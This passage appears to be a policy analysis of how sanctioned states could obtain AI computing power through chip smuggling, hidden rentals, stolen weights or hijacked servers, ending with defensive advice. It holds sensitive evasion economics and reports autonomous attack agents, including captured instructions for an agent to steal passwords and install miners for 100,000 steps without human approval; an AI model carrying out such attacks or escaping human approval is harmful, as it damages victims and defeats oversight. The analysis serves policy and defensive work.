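cost per useful GPU-hour = (purchase or labour + concealment + expected loss) ÷ GPU-hours delivered

Purchase or labour covers what the state needs to obtain the computing: the manufacturer's price plus electricity for smuggled chips, the ordinary rent for rented servers, or the hackers' time for hacked computers. Concealment covers what it needs to stay hidden. A buyer of smuggled chips pays the smugglers' premium, which was about $10,400 per chip in the $230 million Chinese order, and a hidden tenant pays the intermediary's fee. An intruder pays no such fee but has to leave part of the server idle, which reduces the hours delivered.

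Expected loss is the chance of losing something multiplied by its value. If customs officers seize one shipment in five, the buyer loses one for every four that arrive, which adds a quarter to the price of each shipment that arrives. Chinese resale prices should already reflect losses on the way into China, so the extra risk for the other three states comes from the journey out of China.

The bottom of the formula counts only hours that advance the job, 70,080 of them for job A.

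| Input | Low cost | Central | High cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100 with its share of the server | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Low: reported Chinese price; doubling assumed |
| Shipments seized | None | None | One in five | Assumed |
| H100 rent per hour | $2.74 | $2.74 | $4.50 | Measured |
| Intermediary's fee, as a share of the rent | 28% | 100% | 106% | Assumed, from smuggling premiums |
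| Rental accounts closed in a year | None | None | Three | Assumed |
| Labour per intrusion | $2,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Loss when the owner evicts the intruder | None | $5,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Dwell time | 122 days | 30 days | 14 days | Low and high measured for intrusions in general; central assumed |
| Share of a hijacked server used | 50% | 50% | 50% | Assumed |

The high rent is what the cloud company Nebius has charged for an H100 since 1 October 2026, up from $3.85, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Older chips can be much cheaper. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median advertised price of $1.60 an hour in November for chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100 but also weaker models.

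The dwell times come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intruder stayed for 14 days overall, but for 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers. These figures probably overstate how long a hijacker would last, because an intruder using eight GPUs at full capacity is easier to notice than a spy quietly reading email.

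The labour figures are the least reliable inputs. Someone who buys a working password might spend $2,000, while a skilled team that needs several months to break in could easily spend more than $50,000.

### Pricing the three jobs

For job A, the central estimate for renting is $2.74 × 2 = $5.48 per GPU-hour, or $384,000 for the year. The high case is $4.50 per GPU-hour plus a 106% fee, or $650,000 for the year. Each of its three closures adds a month of prepaid rent (about $26,000) and $10,000 for a new front company, bringing the total to about $760,000.

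A smuggled server costs $800,000 in the central case and uses $10,000 of electricity a year. If the state threw the server away after job A, each hour would cost $11.56. If it kept the server for the usual working life of 3.9 years, each hour would cost $3.07. The high case adds $200,000 for seizures, which raises these hourly costs to $14.41 and $3.80.

If each hijacked server costs $15,000 in labour and losses, its 2,880 GPU-hours cost $5.21 each. Job A would take about 24 intrusions and cost about $365,000. That is close to the central cost of renting only because of the round numbers chosen for labour and losses. The job would take six intrusions and cost $12,000 with the low inputs, or 52 intrusions and $5.2 million with the high ones.

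| | Smuggling | Renting | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A, total | $410,000–$1.01 million | $246,000–$760,000 | $12,000–$5.2 million |
| Job A, per GPU-hour | $5.85–$14.41 | $3.51–$10.82 | $0.17–$74 |
| Job B, total | $46–$110 on a server the state already owns | $1,100–$10,100 | $2,000–$100,000 |
| Job C, total | $5 billion–$12.5 billion upfront | $1.2 billion–$3.2 billion | No meaningful figure |

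The price of job B depends mostly on fixed costs. The rent is $88 to $144, and the intermediary adds an assumed $1,000 to $10,000. The hijacking figure is the cost of one intrusion. Nobody would buy a server just for a four-hour job, but a state that already has one for job A can use it for job B at almost no extra cost.

For job C, the smuggling figure is the full price of 100,000 H100s. The state would still own the chips after 145 days, and if their price is spread over their working life, the training run's share is between $560 million and $1.3 billion. The rental figure leaves out account closures, which would probably ruin a run of this size. There is no figure for hijacking because the hacked servers would not form a usable training cluster.

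Newer chips improve the case for smuggling. In July 2025, a server with eight B200s sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% above the standard price, according to DigiTimes (2025). If a B200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100, the server costs 62 to 72 cents per H100-hour of work before electricity, less than half the cost of a smuggled H100 at Chinese prices. Renting newer chips brings no such saving. At the $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes reported in November, a rented B200 costs $3.81 per H100-hour of work.

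### How weights change the job

The formula leaves out weights because a model file adds no GPU-hours. A state that downloads or steals a model does job A, and perhaps job B, instead of job C.

Some hacking work requires even less computing than job A. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the computing needed for several kinds of AI-powered attack, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the model. It concluded that ten Nvidia V100s, chips from 2017, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign it considered. Ten V100s cost thousands of dollars on eBay, and the controls on advanced chips don't cover them. North Korea still couldn't import them lawfully, but a state that needs so little computing has hardly any reason to hijack a modern server.

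### How far each route can grow

A state can copy downloaded or stolen weights as often as it likes, though a theft yields only the models within the thief's reach.

Russia has obtained up to about 8,900 smuggled GPUs through one Indian company, so "thousands" is a fair estimate of what a sanctioned state could get by smuggling. North Korea might get fewer.

The largest rentals are by Chinese companies that can sign contracts in their own names. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through the provider Aolani Cloud. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s, enough to complete job C in about 160 days. But the build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, and a front company for Iran could hardly place such an order without being asked who owns it. A few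 hundred chips is a more plausible limit for a hidden tenant, though there is no public case to check this against.

Smuggled chips can be split among several sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who hides from regulators by spreading chips over small sites with ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s. Seven sites with 16 Nvidia GH200s each could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, within about two years. The hardware would cost $6.3 million at lawful prices, and a sanctioned state could still afford it at twice that price.

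Larger runs get expensive quickly. A run of 10^26 operations, a fifth of job C, would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, according to the simulation. Even then, the model would be only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about 2×10^25 operations. These results extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8×10^23 operations. The idea is credible for smaller runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

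The developer Rahman describes owns its machines, so the result doesn't carry over to hijacking. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3, it had one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. Hijackers who kept each eight-GPU server for 30 days would lose a server every 5,760 GPU-hours even if they used it fully, about nine times as often. They would also have to break into a replacement each time. Tens of hijacked servers at once seems a reasonable upper limit for a state that wants modern GPUs, but this is a guess.

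### Who notices, and what the state loses

Nobody is likely to notice a state downloading an open model, and the state would lose nothing if somebody did. Customs officers, the manufacturer or prosecutors can discover smuggling. If they discover it before delivery, the state loses the shipment, worth $800,000 for one server in the central case. Often they discover it only after delivery, as in the Supermicro case, and the buyer keeps the chips.

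A cloud provider may take days or months to notice a suspicious tenant. The state then loses the account, any prepaid rent and whatever files it left behind. Governments can also learn from the rental. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that the US government may have left cloud access unregulated partly because it lets the government observe Chinese technology companies and gives it leverage over them. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that a government can tighten restrictions on rented computing in real time, which it can't do with a chip that has already left the country.

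If a model's weights are stolen, probably only the victim could notice, according to the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*. If the theft were discovered, the thief would still have the file but would lose access to the laboratory, which it might need to steal the next model.

Hijacking puts the most at risk for the least computing power. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims found the first evidence of an intrusion, up from 43% the year before. Once victims investigate, they may find everything the intruder was doing. UNC6508, the suspected Chinese group that may have run models in its victims' clouds, collected intelligence from September 2023 to November 2025, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. Few intelligence services would risk two years of access to military research for half a server's computing,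 worth about $7,900 a month. If the victim is unimportant, the state risks losing only its entry point and perhaps some tools.

| Route | Cost | Scale for these three states | Who notices, when, and what the state loses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Almost nothing | Unlimited copies, no chips | Probably nobody; nothing | High, but new releases could stop |
| Smuggling chips | About $3 per GPU-hour over a chip's life, $12 if used for one year | Thousands of chips | Customs, manufacturers or prosecutors, often after delivery; a shipment | High once installed |
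| Renting through an intermediary | About $5.50 per GPU-hour | Hundreds of chips | The provider, in days to months; an account and its files | Medium |
| Stealing weights | Unknown | The models within reach, no chips | The laboratory, possibly never; a way into the laboratory | High for the file, but the lead lasts months |
| Hijacking computers | About $5 per GPU-hour, but possibly 17 cents or $74 | Tens of servers | The owner, often within two weeks to four months; an entry point | Low |

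The reliability ratings reflect both how long access is likely to last and how easily it can be replaced. No outsider can switch off a smuggled server. A renter who loses an account can move to another provider, but hackers who lose access to a computer have to find a new victim.

### Which routes combine

Running open weights on a smuggled server gives the state the most independence, but delivery takes time, so the state could rent a server in the meantime. Eight H100s would cost about $96,000 to rent for thirteen weeks in the central case, and the team could then copy everything to its own machine.

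Open weights also suit hacked computers, because the model file contains no secrets and the state still has the model if the victim evicts it. No AI company is monitoring use, so detection depends more on the victim's own security controls, as Ticong notes of the suspected UNC6508 activity. The victim may still recover the intruder's questions and documents.

Stolen weights are a poor match for hacked computers. If the owner of a hacked server found a closed model on it, the laboratory would learn of a theft it might otherwise never have discovered. The state would save a few thousand dollars in rent but risk exposing a model that could give it months of advantage. It would do better to run the stolen model on smuggled chips in a building it controls. Renting is safer than hijacking, but the provider's staff or a court order could still expose the weights.

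Some pairs of routes add almost nothing. A state gains little by stealing a model that an open one already matches. Hijacked machines also don't help much with a training run on smuggled chips. Ten eight-GPU servers at half capacity would add the equivalent of 40 GPUs to a cluster of 1,000, but their connections would be slow and the state would often lose access to them. Stolen AI accounts don't improve a state's own server, because using them requires neither weights nor chips. But the state can use the closed model for difficult questions that reveal nothing secret and its own model for the rest.

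### Changing the assumptions

Doubling the smuggling premium hardly changes the ranking. In the two orders with known premiums, it would raise the price of an H100 from about $50,000 to between $58,500 and $78,000. Compared with undisguised rental at $2.74 an hour, buying would then pay off after 2.6 to 3.4 years instead of 2.2, still within the chip's working life. The central case already assumes a higher price of $100,000 per chip.

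Rental prices matter more, and they have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent GPUs from cloud companies in 2026 and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. At Nebius's price of $4.50 per GPU-hour, a server bought at the Chinese price would pay for itself in only 1.3 years. Smuggled H100s could also get cheaper, because legal sales of H200s would leave fewer buyers for them. The US began licensing H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 could reach Chinese companies.

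Cutting the dwell time to three days hurts hijacking much more. Each server would yield 288 GPU-hours, so job A would take 243 successful intrusions, or one every 36 hours. At $15,000 each, they would cost $3.6 million. To match the central cost of renting, each would have to cost less than $1,600, including anything the state lost when the owner discovered the intrusion. Job B would be unaffected.

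Breaching a large cluster has the opposite effect. Suppose a team spends $500,000 to get into a cluster of 1,000 H100s and stays for 30 days. Using half the capacity would give it 360,000 GPU-hours, five times what job A needs, at $1.39 each. But the owner would lose about $1 million of computing in a month and would almost certainly look for the cause. At 5% of capacity, the team would get only 36,000 GPU-hours, at $13.89 each. It would have to use about 13% of the cluster to bring its cost per GPU-hour below the central cost of renting.

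A breach of one of the world's largest clusters would yield more computing power. Using 5% of 100,000 H100s for a month would provide 3.6 million GPU-hours, which is more than Kimi K2's main training run used but only 1% of job C. The owners of such clusters also have strong reasons to track how each chip is used, and a single discovery would end all the work, whereas a team with 100 separate victims would lose them one at a time.

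### What policy researchers have compared

Policy researchers have mostly compared smuggling with renting, and mostly for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called remote cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted organisations. That matches the cost estimates for jobs lasting a year or less. The description fits Chinese companies better than North Korean or Iranian ones, which have to hide who they are. The paper also predates the November rule on data centres that serve embargoed countries.

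In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that smuggling through shell companies that place many small orders would reduce the computing power each dollar buys by 20%, while using real cloud companies as fronts would reduce it by only 3%. In the cost formula, these losses would raise the price of each hour by 25% and 3%. Their ranges were very wide, and they assumed that smugglers would make no profit. The premiums in the known Chinese orders were 28% and 106%, so much of what a buyer pays for concealment may be the smuggler's profit.

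Grunewald and Aird also expected the cloud fronts to move about ten times as many chips as the shell companies in 2025, 14,000 against 1,500. The allegations against Megaspeed fit that pattern. But Grunewald and Aird's overall forecast was far too low. They thought smugglers aiming for large volumes could bring 5,500 chips into China in 2025, while Epoch AI puts the number at about 280,000.

Researchers also expect buyers to switch routes when one becomes harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes earlier work that lists smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud access as the short-term options, and predicts that people without high-end chips will look for ways to use larger numbers of weaker ones. North Korea's research on gaming cards is an example.

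Hijacked computers are not on that list. The House committee's report also leaves them out, although it covers lawful purchases, offshore clouds, smuggling and distillation. The omission makes sense for China, because a company that can lease 36,000 chips in Malaysia has little use for a hacked server it may lose within two weeks.

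## When would hijacked computers be the preferred route?

Hackers who can break into a company can usually steal something worth more than its computing time. In the earlier comparison, hijacking cost about as much as renting, but that left out the money or secrets the same hackers could have stolen instead. This opportunity cost makes hijacking a poor choice for most jobs. The exceptions are mostly small jobs on machines that hold nothing else the state wants, or work on data inside a network its spies have already entered.

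### What else the hackers could take

The 2,880 GPU-hours from one hijacked server are worth about $8,600 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. EconoTimes put the H100's market rent at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, which would make them worth about $8,500. A sanctioned state that would otherwise pay an intermediary double the market rent would save about $17,000.

North Korea's hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, enough to rent about 670 million GPU-hours at $3 each. Getting as much from hijacked servers would take roughly 240,000 of them for a month each. The real purchasing power is much lower, because launderers take a share and few sellers would deal with North Korea. But even if launderers kept half the money and intermediaries doubled the rent, the rest would pay for job A more than 2,400 times, so a shortage of willing sellers would limit North Korea long before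 a shortage of money did.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes North Korean hackers who used their control of a victim's computers to steal money. In 2025 a group that Google calls UNC4899 tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency organisation into opening a malicious file. From the developer's work computer, the hackers reached the organisation's Kubernetes system, which runs workloads across many machines, and could run their own programs there. They used this access to find a database password, take over several high-value accounts and withdraw several million dollars in cryptocurrency. At double the November rent, each million dollars would rent eight H100s for about 2.4 years.

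The hackers in this theft found a more profitable use for a cluster than running AI on it, but the case is weak evidence of how such groups usually choose. UNC4899 targeted a cryptocurrency organisation, so it was probably after money from the start. Google Cloud mentions no GPUs in the system, and without them the hackers could not have run a large model at a useful speed. Google Cloud also attributes the theft to North Korea with only moderate confidence. Thefts are also more likely to become public, because an owner will notice missing millions sooner than a few hijacked GPUs. A North Korean break-in at a university with many GPUs and no cryptocurrency would be a better test, but no such case is public.

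Broader figures also suggest that attackers seldom break in for computing power. In the second half of 2025, attackers targeted data in 73% of the cloud break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigated and committed fraud or financial theft in another 15%. They took over the victim's resources in only 5%, and Google Cloud's examples involve sending phishing messages, not running AI. These figures probably understate the theft of computing time, because a company is more likely to call in investigators over stolen data than over a large bill. Criminals do take computing time when it is easy to get. Within about 48 hours of the disclosure of one serious software flaw in 2025, attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners on vulnerable machines.

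Hackers could also do both, running a model on the victim's GPUs while they look for money or secrets. The danger is that the extra load gets them caught before they find anything. Running the model makes sense only if:

value of the computing > extra chance of early discovery × value of everything else the access could yield

The table applies this to the $17,000 that one hijacked server could save a sanctioned state.

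| Value of what else the hackers could take | Highest extra chance of discovery worth accepting |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 85% |
| $100,000 | 17% |
| $1 million | 1.7% |
| $5 million | 0.3% |

Running eight GPUs at half capacity for a month would almost certainly raise the chance of discovery by more than 1.7 percentage points. A group whose access is worth a million dollars would therefore be better off not using the GPUs. A small start-up's forgotten test server, with good GPUs and no valuable data, is a much better candidate for hijacking.

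Thieves can also make money from stolen AI access. CrowdStrike found that cloud-focused crime rose 171% in its latest reporting period, though that category includes credential theft and cryptocurrency mining as well as the abuse of AI models. Business Standard notes that AI access is relatively easy to turn into cash because the thief doesn't have to steal and sell a company's data. But a state that resold the access would gain money, which it could spend on a server of its own.

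### Five reasons to hijack anyway

The best-documented motive for using hijacked computers is to hide from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, sharing intelligence with the authorities where it thought that appropriate. UNC6508, the suspected Chinese group, would have avoided such monitoring by running models in its victims' clouds. But a state can also avoid it by running a downloaded model on its own server, and North Korea's Kimsuky had already installed the software to do this.

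Hijacking a computer can also expose the attacker's prompts. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Markovic, attackers who thought they had found a free model sent the decoy their complete working instructions. Attackers who want secrecy therefore have good reason to avoid commercial AI services, but a stranger's computer is a poor alternative.

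The case for hijacking is stronger when a model can sort documents inside the victim's network, because spies who copy everything out risk setting off an alarm. A model with 30 billion parameters would need roughly 104 GPU-hours to read an archive of 2.5 billion tokens (about 10 gigabytes of text), or 13 hours on an eight-GPU server. Renting the same computing time would cost only about $300, so the main benefit of hijacking is that the spies can copy less data out of the network.

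Hackers can instead copy the data out slowly. UNC1549, a group linked to Iran, stayed in one victim's network for over two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data, according to Google Cloud. That averages less than 1.4 gigabytes a day, and the group could sort the files on its own computers. Hijacking could still be the better option where the victim has idle GPUs and watches outgoing traffic closely. This is the most convincing of the five reasons, but it helps with one espionage operation and doesn't give the state a lasting supply of computing power.

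A state might also hijack computers for a short, urgent job just after losing its usual supply, but this would make sense only if it had lost all its other sources at once and its hackers were already inside a suitable server. One night on that server would be enough for job B. Without existing access, finding a suitable victim could easily take longer than renting from another provider. A cautious state could also keep a spare eight-GPU server on rent, for about $34,000 a month at double the November price. There is no public case of North Korea, Iran or Russia hijacking GPUs in an emergency.

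A hacking unit may have little money of its own even if its government is rich. It may have access to dozens of foreign networks but need a superior's permission to spend $400,000 on a server. The evidence for this is indirect. Andariel, another North Korean group, once used a hacked server to mine only about $25,000 of cryptocurrency, which would matter more to a unit than to a government. Kimsuky's use of free software could also reflect a small budget, but it could just as easily reflect inexperience.

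Such a unit could also cheaply run a small model on an ordinary PC or buy a stolen account. At the largest black-market discount, the top ChatGPT or Claude subscription, which 龙 lists at $200 a month, would cost $6. But neither option provides a large model in secret, and hacking a server takes only the unit's own time. Hijacking could therefore be the best choice for the unit even if it is a bad one for the state, whose other operations might suffer if the victim investigates.

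The last possible reason is disguise, since traffic from a hospital or university attracts less suspicion than traffic from Pyongyang. SiliconANGLE reports that in one campaign Google described in September 2026, AI agents worked from inside the victim's cloud, so their traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. UNC6508 also sent traffic through computers in the United States, according to Ticong. But disguise does not require hijacking a computer with GPUs, because hackers can pass their traffic through any ordinary hacked computer while the model runs on the state's own server.

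### If AI agents do the breaking in

These judgments assume that skilled hackers are scarce, and AI is starting to change that. As of September 2026, Google had not seen a fully automated attack system used against real targets, but by November it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, whose operators Google has not linked to any state. The system analyzes security updates to work out which flaws they fix, then writes and launches attacks on computers that lack the updates. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may not explain the whole increase, but break-ins are probably getting easier.

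Attackers also have more computers to hijack, because many large companies are installing their own AI servers. Google's John Hultquist expects attackers to target these servers because computing power is so expensive. 龙 reports that Hultquist also thinks stolen AI resources give attackers an economic advantage, since defenders pay full price for theirs.

Cheaper break-ins could make hijacking the cheapest source of computing power. If AI agents cut the labour cost of each hijacked server from $10,000 to $1,000, and the loss on discovery stayed at $5,000, each GPU-hour would cost $2.08 instead of $5.21. That is less than a GPU-hour costs on a smuggled server that the state keeps for its full working life. Job A would cost about $146,000 on hijacked servers, compared with $413,000 for a hidden rental at double the November price.

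Those savings depend on how long the intruder goes unnoticed. According to Otto, Google found that automated attacks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. At $6,000 per server, hijacking is cheaper than hidden rental only if access lasts more than about 11 days. If owners find the intruder after three days, the cost rises to nearly $21 per GPU-hour.

Automated attacks may also reach machines without GPUs, such as ordinary web servers. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that the operator of exploit_agent seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not disclosed how many organisations the system successfully attacked, so its cost per successful break-in is unknown. More attackers would also mean more competition for each machine, and the operator of exploit_agent had a script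 for deleting rivals' hidden access.

Automation would also make theft and espionage more profitable. The table compares a month of hijacked computing with a $1 million theft, using the same costs.

| | Value | Profit with human hackers | Profit with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing from one server | $17,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Theft of $1 million | $1,000,000 | $985,000 | $994,000 |

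Hijacking and theft each gain $9,000 per break-in. This greatly improves the return on hijacking but barely changes the return on theft, which remains about 90 times as profitable. As long as a state can attack only a limited number of victims, it should still steal money and secrets first. The record of North Korean groups suggests they would use cheaper break-ins mainly to steal cryptocurrency.

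The argument weakens if break-ins become so easy that the state can both rob the rich victims and hijack the GPUs of the others. Hijacking would then be better than renting for some small jobs, especially those that can stop and restart without much loss. It would still not help with job C. For a government as rich as North Korea's, saving some $270,000 on job A may not be worth managing two dozen break-ins.

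Attacks run by AI agents are probably the most natural use for hijacked computers. They consist of many short tasks, and if one machine disappears, another can take over. An investigator who traces an attack to its source finds another victim. Symantec captured instructions for an agent of this kind, which was to use a hijacked model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A state could build something similar, and the model's work would produce further access. In this case, too, the operators wanted money and passwords, and used hijacked AI to get them.

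### If controls get tighter

Tighter controls would push states towards hijacking only if they closed the other routes more effectively than existing controls have. According to Johnson, the US rule of November 2026 targets the training of advanced models. Hijacked computers are a poor substitute for rented ones at that scale. Replacing the chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would take more than 1,400 hijacked servers at any one time, each with eight H100s and running at half capacity.

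A state that needs only one server could switch to smuggling, and North Korea could afford one even if controls raised the black-market price tenfold. But delivery could take months, and the state might use hijacked computers while it waits. A price rise would also affect a unit without its own budget much more than it would affect the government.

Restrictions on closed models are more likely to encourage crime, because a sanctioned state has few legal ways to use them. The security company Truesec expects American efforts to keep the latest models from countries such as China to increase LLMjacking. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* had already linked these thefts to sanctions evasion when Claude 3 Opus was still a recent model. Korean was the second most common language in the prompts Sysdig analysed, at 10%, after English. This is very weak evidence of North Korean involvement,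 since South Koreans also write in Korean.

Chip controls could have a similar effect by slowing the development of open models. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, might not appear until 2027 because of the American limits. The gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. A state that hijacks GPUs normally runs an open model on them, so the GPUs would become less useful to it as open models fell further behind closed ones. Stolen accounts and weights would become more valuable because they give access to closed models. Tighter chip controls might therefore lead to more theft from AI companies and their customers without making hijacked GPUs much more attractive.

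### What regulators, cloud companies and GPU owners can do

Chip controls are badly suited to detecting hijacking. A hijacked GPU stays where its lawful owner installed it, so a location check would not flag it. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as Russia and Iran to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That requirement would miss a hijacker, because the customer on record is a genuine company or university.

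Officials who want to make job A harder would do better to focus on small resales and front companies. Doing so can delay a determined government and raise its costs, but it probably can't stop that government from getting a single server. Controls on large sales and leases remain useful against near-frontier training because hijacked computers can't replace the computing power those controls block. Officials should also expect some blocked buyers and renters to use stolen accounts instead, and judge the controls partly by whether such thefts increase.

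Cloud companies are better placed to notice a hijacked account. They can see when an account that has never used GPUs suddenly starts several, and they can contact the owner through a second channel before allowing more. Refunding the disputed charges does not solve the security problem, which is more important. Ticong advises universities and research centres to treat unusual cloud activity as a possible security problem as well as a cost problem.

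Stolen computing worth $8,500 is likely to be the smallest part of the damage to a GPU cluster's owner. An intruder who can start a model on the cluster may also be able to read the research stored there, which is probably worth more. Ticong recommends tracing any sudden GPU use to an approved project and a named user. If nobody can explain it, the owner should revoke the intruder's sessions and replace exposed passwords before deleting the unknown servers, then check whether any information was taken. Deleting the servers first would alert the intruder while they can still get back in.

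Owners can also prevent many break-ins by fixing known flaws quickly. Hultquist, quoted by Matthews, says that even with AI, attackers mostly use "known, unfixed issues". Google Cloud recommends blocking attacks on a newly disclosed flaw within 24 hours and installing the full fix within 72. The temporary block matters because attackers have installed cryptocurrency miners as soon as 48 hours after a flaw was disclosed.
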